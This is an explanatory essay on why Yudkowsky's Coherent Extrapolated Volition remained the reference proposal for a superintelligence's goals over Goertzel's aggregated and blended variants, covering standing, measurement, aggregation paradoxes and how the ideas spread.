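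He argued more convincingly that if one team builds an AI for its own wishes, everyone with different values has a reason to stop it, by force if necessary, but they can safely support a team that commits itself to humanity's shared wishes. The opponent replied that donors would prefer a team whose values were close to their own, and that no government could prove it wasn't secretly building an AI for itself. Both points seem right, so the argument depends on a way to make such a commitment believable.

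### Which wishes does the AI measure?

The opponent of extrapolation preferred to work from people's present values. He didn't think this meant an AI should give someone a blue box he wanted if it contained something deadly. The person also wants to live, so the AI can weigh these two present wishes against each other and refuse. It can also consider the person's predicted future wishes, as long as his present wishes guide how far it steers him towards them.

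Another participant asked him to imagine a thirty-year space voyage. He could choose the food himself, with no time for research, or leave the choice to an expert who had analysed his body's needs. He chose the expert, but pointed out that nutrition has fairly objective answers, whereas many choices about values don't. He wanted an AI that gives advice and lets people decide wherever they can recover from a mistake.

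This suits everyday decisions better than the design of a superintelligence, where a mistake may be permanent. Present wishes are also harder to measure than he suggested. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The results ranged from −6%, at which a benefit next year is worth slightly more than the same benefit now, to an infinite rate, at which a future benefit is worth nothing. Some of the variation came from the kind of benefit, but much of it seemed to come from the method. By choosing a method, a designer may therefore be deciding how much weight the AI gives the future.

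Extrapolation doesn't remove the need to choose whose wishes count, and Baum doubts that it reliably improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. The example should worry anyone who wants to extrapolate the values of a small group of thoughtful people, though one philosopher is not much evidence about people in general, and humanity as a whole would be unlikely to agree with him.

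### Adding them up

Even complete and accurate measurements may not give one answer. Baum uses a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three people rank and score the possible uses of a valley:

- Xavier: farm 10, forest 9, town 0
- Yasmin: forest 10, town 5, farm 0
- Zoe: town 10, farm 1, forest 0

By two votes to one, they prefer the farm to the forest, the forest to the town, and the town to the farm, so majority voting produces no winner. Adding their scores does, because the forest gets 19, the town 15 and the farm 11. But if Zoe's feelings are really twice as strong as her scores show, her scores should be doubled, and the town wins with 25. Yudkowsky wants to weigh how strongly people feel as well as how many people feel that way, so he needs a common scale for different people's feelings, and nobody has one.

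Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything else. If one person thinks serious pollution is always forbidden, and another thinks it is always forbidden to restrict driving, an AI may find two conflicting wishes that are both infinitely strong. It can cap the strength of each wish, but then it misrepresents what both people believe.

The designers must also decide how much agreement to require. A participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that with a high threshold, a small minority who think death is good for people could stop the AI from curing ageing. With a low threshold, 99% of humanity could agree to kill the remaining 1%. The AI can't use CEV to set the threshold, because it needs a threshold to run CEV for the first time.

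Yudkowsky's rule that "no" should count for more than "yes" helps only if the AI itself would do the killing. If other people are the killers, the AI has to act to stop them, and the rule could make it harder to get the agreement it needs to do so. Another participant noticed that the 2004 essay doesn't settle whether an AI should protect an unpopular minority or leave it alone when there is no agreement.

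The variants answer Baum's three questions differently:

| | CEV | CAV | CBV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing** | All living humans at first; their extrapolated wishes may change this | The population whose goals and beliefs the designers collect | The people who take part |
| **Measurement** | An AI predicts what people would want under improved conditions | Brain scans or surveys of present goals and beliefs | People explain their views to one another |
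| **Aggregation** | Strong agreement, with no formula | The best score on four criteria, including average similarity | A blend that all parties accept |

Dr. Evil would do best against CAV, because his trillion copies would dominate the average similarity and CAV needs no minimum level of agreement. He might also win against CEV, unless the designers counted his copies as one person or gave the remaining 0.9% a strong enough "no". Copying himself would gain him nothing under the strict version of CBV, because everyone has a veto and he could block any blend he disliked without copies.

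## Why did the original remain the reference point?

Since 2012, people who write about what a superintelligence should want have kept citing CEV but seldom mentioned CAV or CBV. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a widely read book on the risks of advanced AI, has a section on CEV. Bostrom gave much the same reasons for it as Yudkowsky had, including that it leaves room for moral growth and weakens the incentive to race to build the first superintelligence. He also pointed out, as Goertzel had suspected in 2010, that CEV has many free parameters, such as whether to extrapolate the volition of embryos or people with severe dementia.

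LessWrong's wiki entries on the variants explain them through CEV. The entry on CAV introduces it as one of Goertzel's two responses to CEV, and the entry on CBV describes it as a clarification of CAV that Goertzel made while trying to develop an alternative to CEV. Arbital's much longer page on CEV doesn't mention Goertzel.

Editors also kept updating the CEV pages for longer. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on CAV dates from 2020, while editors updated LessWrong's copy of the Arbital page in August 2023 and its shorter entry on Yudkowsky's proposal in February 2025. These dates are weak evidence of interest, since an edit can be minor.

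Newer proposals also start from CEV. Krzysztof Sołoducha has suggested a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition" that would reflect the moral preferences of different cultural groups. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes itself in its subtitle as an alternative to CEV. The post mentions Claude 4.5, so it dates from late 2025 at the earliest. It proposes defining human values by the evolutionary reasons people have them, which might also explain when moral intuitions go wrong. It calls CEV the long-standing proposal and says no replacement has won wide acceptance.

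Even Goertzel compared his own approach to CEV in his 2024 paper on metagoals. The variants did get some attention. Cox built on Goertzel and Pitt's paper in 2015, but mainly took up its general aim of improving the odds of a good outcome.

Most of this evidence comes from LessWrong and related sites, where many people already knew Yudkowsky's work, so it is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. Bostrom's book and Goertzel's own comparison are better evidence. None of these writers explained why they preferred to discuss CEV, so the reasons below are inferences from what they and their critics wrote.

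### What CAV gave up

In 2004 Yudkowsky listed seven aims for CEV, and CAV could serve several of them about as well. For example, it doesn't give the programmers' wishes extra weight, and people would have less reason to fight over it than over a goal one group had picked. But Yudkowsky also wanted to allow for moral growth, and to spare humanity an eternity of wishing the programmers had chosen differently. CAV serves these two aims much less well because it summarises what people want today. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel himself called CAV "rather boring" compared with CEV.

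Arbital illustrates the problem with the question of what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. CAV would probably have produced a similar result, since it selects goals close to the ones people already hold.

Goertzel expected CAV to evolve along with humanity, so the Greeks' descendants could have run it again when opinions changed. But by then their opinions would have been shaped by a superintelligence that had promoted glorious death for generations. CAV also has no test for whether a change of opinion is an improvement. Arbital's version of CEV counts a change as progress if it would come from learning more facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. People can dispute that test, but it at least allows for the possibility that the Greeks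 were wrong about battle.

Some of the written record supports this explanation. The LessWrong participant who called CAV an identity function in 2011 was complaining that it left people's hatreds as they were. The edit history of LessWrong's entry on CAV is weaker evidence. An early version presented the "bad" aspects that CAV keeps as part of what made CAV more human, and a later editor rewrote the sentence to present them as a drawback of letting people sort out their own inconsistencies.

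The loss of moral growth can't be the whole explanation. In CBV, people learn from one another and change their minds before settling on anything, which restores some of the growth that CAV gave up. If growth had been the main obstacle, CBV should have done better than CAV, but it seems to have attracted even less discussion.

### One outline against another

A new proposal is more likely to replace an old one if it lets people do something they couldn't do before. A working prototype might have done this for CAV, but nobody seems to have built one. When Ed Porter listed factors that CAV had left out, Goertzel replied that the proposal was "just a blog post" sketching the basic idea. A researcher dissatisfied with CEV's missing details would have found different details missing from CAV.

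CEV was at least as unfinished as its variants, so their incompleteness explains why people had little reason to switch, but not why they liked CEV in the first place. Greater precision wouldn't necessarily have been enough to replace CEV. Christiano's 2012 definition was far more exact than CEV, CAV or CBV, but it didn't become the usual point of comparison.

As an outline, CEV had the advantage that its gaps resembled questions scholars already studied. *Beginning resources for CEV research* sent readers to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, for an account of what people want now. For extrapolation, it suggested work on reflective equilibrium and on what fully informed people would want. It warned that this philosophy was only marginally relevant and that someone would have to create "an entirely new literature" on extrapolation, but a philosopher who read the list could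 still see where to begin.

CAV was also related to academic research, especially work on belief merging, which Goertzel's post didn't mention. A computer scientist working on merging databases would have had no particular reason to read a blog post about the goals of a superintelligence.

### Who heard about the variants

The 2011 reading list includes two essays on CEV itself, Yudkowsky's and Tarleton's, and Yudkowsky's posts on metaethics. It omits CAV, which had appeared the year before, and this suggests that Goertzel's choice of outlet mattered. He published CAV on his personal blog, and he and Pitt published CBV in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small online journal. By contrast, the Singularity Institute issued both CEV essays, and Muehlhauser and Helm recommended the same general approach in a chapter for academic readers.

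The Institute's efforts were modest. In 2010 a LessWrong reader complained that there had been only two papers on CEV in six years, and that nobody else in philosophy seemed interested. A defender of the Institute replied that it was very small, and that Yudkowsky had spent nearly four years writing about rationality instead of doing research. That writing probably did more for CEV than any paper about it. It brought together thousands of readers who knew how Yudkowsky thought about ethics, and some of them later wrote the wikis and ran the discussions that still cite him.

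Goertzel wasn't obscure. He ran an AI company and, as radical_negative_one notes in *Ben Goertzel*, founded the AGI conference series. But people at his conferences mostly wanted to know how to build a general AI, while Yudkowsky's readers were more likely to ask what goals it should have. This is a guess, as the two audiences overlapped and nobody has measured either.

Goertzel also named his own ideas after CEV, described CAV as being in CEV's general spirit, and advised people to read Yudkowsky's 2004 essay for themselves. Anyone who wanted to understand CAV therefore had to learn about CEV first.

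### An idea that could absorb its critics

Yudkowsky designed CEV to take objections into account. In his essay, someone who imagines a horrible result and thinks "Yuck" has made the kind of judgement that the AI is supposed to extrapolate. If people wouldn't want a soulless machine to predict them, the AI should discover this and stop. If anyone with an open mind would accept some moral theory, the extrapolated people will accept it too. Yudkowsky thought this was better than adding an escape clause to a list of commandments, because the way out was part of the method.

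A supporter of CEV could respond to rival proposals in the same way. If CBV is the best way to choose an AI's goals, people who knew more would presumably see that, and CEV can replace itself with whatever they prefer, so it would turn into CBV. The supporter can therefore agree with everything Goertzel says and still want to begin with CEV. This reasoning would help explain why the variants never became serious competitors if many readers shared it, but the discussions of the time don't show how many did.

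In the 2011 discussion of *Beginning resources for CEV research*, one participant used this feature to answer critics, and another replied that it assumes the process already works. Participants also raised several ways in which an objection could get lost:

- The AI might never scan anyone who holds the objection.
- The value behind the objection might not survive when the AI combines everyone's wishes.
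- The AI might decide that the reasoning is mistaken, and nobody had explained how it would tell.

The last of these is the most troubling. Suppose Elena worries that an AI will treat grief as a defect and remove it. If the procedure models a wiser Elena as someone who no longer grieves, the modeled Elena won't object, and the AI will remove the real Elena's grief. The AI will have considered her worry but dismissed it because of the error she feared.

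The first participant then said the claim was aimed only at people who accept, for the sake of argument, that CEV would work as intended, but still imagine it doing something that would horrify everyone. These people contradict themselves, because a process that correctly finds out what people would want won't choose what all of them would hate. This is a fair point, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts that the process would work.

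CEV's vagueness also allowed it to survive objections that were plainly correct. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in Bostrom's parliament, one of the suggested ways to combine people's wishes. In the original version, if the members can't reach a deal, one of them, chosen at random, gets to decide everything. Suppose 1% of them genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Count a good future as 1, hell as −100 and an empty future as 0. If the talks fail, the other 99% can expect

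$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse than an empty future, so the 1% can demand all the resources in return for not creating hell, and the others do better by accepting. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject choosing a dictator at random. But the 2004 essay had never specified a parliament, so he could drop that version and keep CEV. Goertzel's four criteria were more definite, and so easier to criticize.

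### Was the choice of goal urgent?

In 2004 Yudkowsky compared arguing about an AI's goals to planning the victory party before the revolution has any prospect of success. On SL4, a mailing list for discussing advanced AI, he required anyone who wanted to speculate about what CEV would produce to donate to the Singularity Institute first. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity, the expected arrival of superhuman intelligence. People could still point out problems or discuss technical questions for free.

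Of his three problems, he thought that specifying any goal safely was the hardest, choosing a good goal was the next hardest, and keeping the goal stable was relatively straightforward in theory. He added that a project could fail just as easily at the last step as at the first, so the choice of goal still mattered. But if nobody could yet reliably give an AI *any* chosen goal, it made sense to work on that problem before comparing CEV with CAV.

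Others at the time also gave CEV low priority. One participant in the discussion of *Beginning resources for CEV research* thought CEV had more to do with "policy, public relations, and abstract philosophy" than with the real problem of Friendly AI. Another answered that goal content was one of the real problems, along with goal stability and decision theory. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone explained that the Institute's researchers hadn't worked on CEV much because it wasn't their highest priority.

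Goertzel didn't think goal content was the main difficulty either. He ended *Coherent Aggregated Volition* by saying that the main open question was whether an AI's goals would stay stable as it modified itself and its surroundings changed. He had some ideas about this from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, but left them for a later post.

This is probably the best explanation for the lack of competition. If researchers don't expect to need a goal soon, they can use a placeholder, and they have little reason to spend years deciding which is best. They used CEV rather than CAV largely because more of the people who cared about the question had read Yudkowsky's proposal, which came six years earlier.

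Arbital calls CEV the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with something so complicated. Yudkowsky recommends that the first AI carry out limited tasks instead, and suggests that people could agree in advance to use CEV for the second.

### A shared baseline

In a recent LessWrong exchange, one participant wrote that CEV's creator had disavowed it almost immediately and that nobody really defended it. Another denied both claims and valued CEV mainly as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. On this view, CEV gives people a common baseline for thinking about how to share the gains from AI fairly. The critic withdrew the word "disavowed" but still thought that different ways of idealising people would lead to different answers.

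The idea that Yudkowsky gave up on CEV comes from a wiki entry, which says he considered it obsolete soon after publication because he had conflated two things. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* repeats that he considered it obsolete. The defender in the exchange couldn't tell where the claim about conflation came from, but it is in the 2004 essay.

Two days after the first draft, Yudkowsky realised that he had mixed up two uses of CEV: as the initial dynamic, and as "a Nice Place to Live", a world that people might want to inhabit. "This essay is already obsolete!" he wrote. He had changed his mind about the rules on compromise, but he kept CEV as the initial dynamic and noted in the introduction that the text still wasn't far from the mark.

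Arbital gives an example of how a baseline could help people who disagree. Two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither wants to program the other's figure into an AI, and a figure in between would satisfy neither of them, but they can agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people with different values might agree on CEV before anyone knows what it will produce. CAV is less suited to this because it stays close to present opinions, so a minority could see from a survey that it was likely to lose.

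A commenter on the same page doubted that CEV stands out as clearly as this requires. A rich person might want to weight people by their current influence, and a person with many children might want to include future generations. The commenter added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI. These people could stop the project or start their own, so equal weighting is an odd way to avoid conflict. Yudkowsky's case for equal weights rests on not being a "jerk", but that may not persuade people who have to give up power.

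People can also use CEV as a baseline without accepting it as a plan. Around 2024, when a LessWrong user proposed a way to define an AI's goal, a reader congratulated them on reinventing CEV for a single person. Another participant replied by listing about a dozen earlier objections to CEV. One was that the arguments a person comes to trust may depend on their mood when they first hear them. Another was that there is no standard way to make a human more intelligent, so designers would have to make arbitrary choices. The participant wanted someone to collect these objections in one place because ideas like CEV were still common on the site.

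The replies defended something looser than the original proposal. One person saw CEV as a general direction to follow, and suggested extrapolating people only to a moderately superhuman level, where the results might still be sensible. Another accepted that CEV couldn't produce a single best answer, but argued that people would love many possible futures and that an AI that picked any of them at random would have done very well.

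That is a reasonable defence of CEV as a direction, but it also strengthens the case for Goertzel's approach. He too expected a family of acceptable answers, and he thought a rough summary of human values might be good enough. If an approximate answer will do, CEV's supporters need another reason to prefer CEV to CAV. They still have one when a majority holds a cruel goal that better information or longer reflection would remove.
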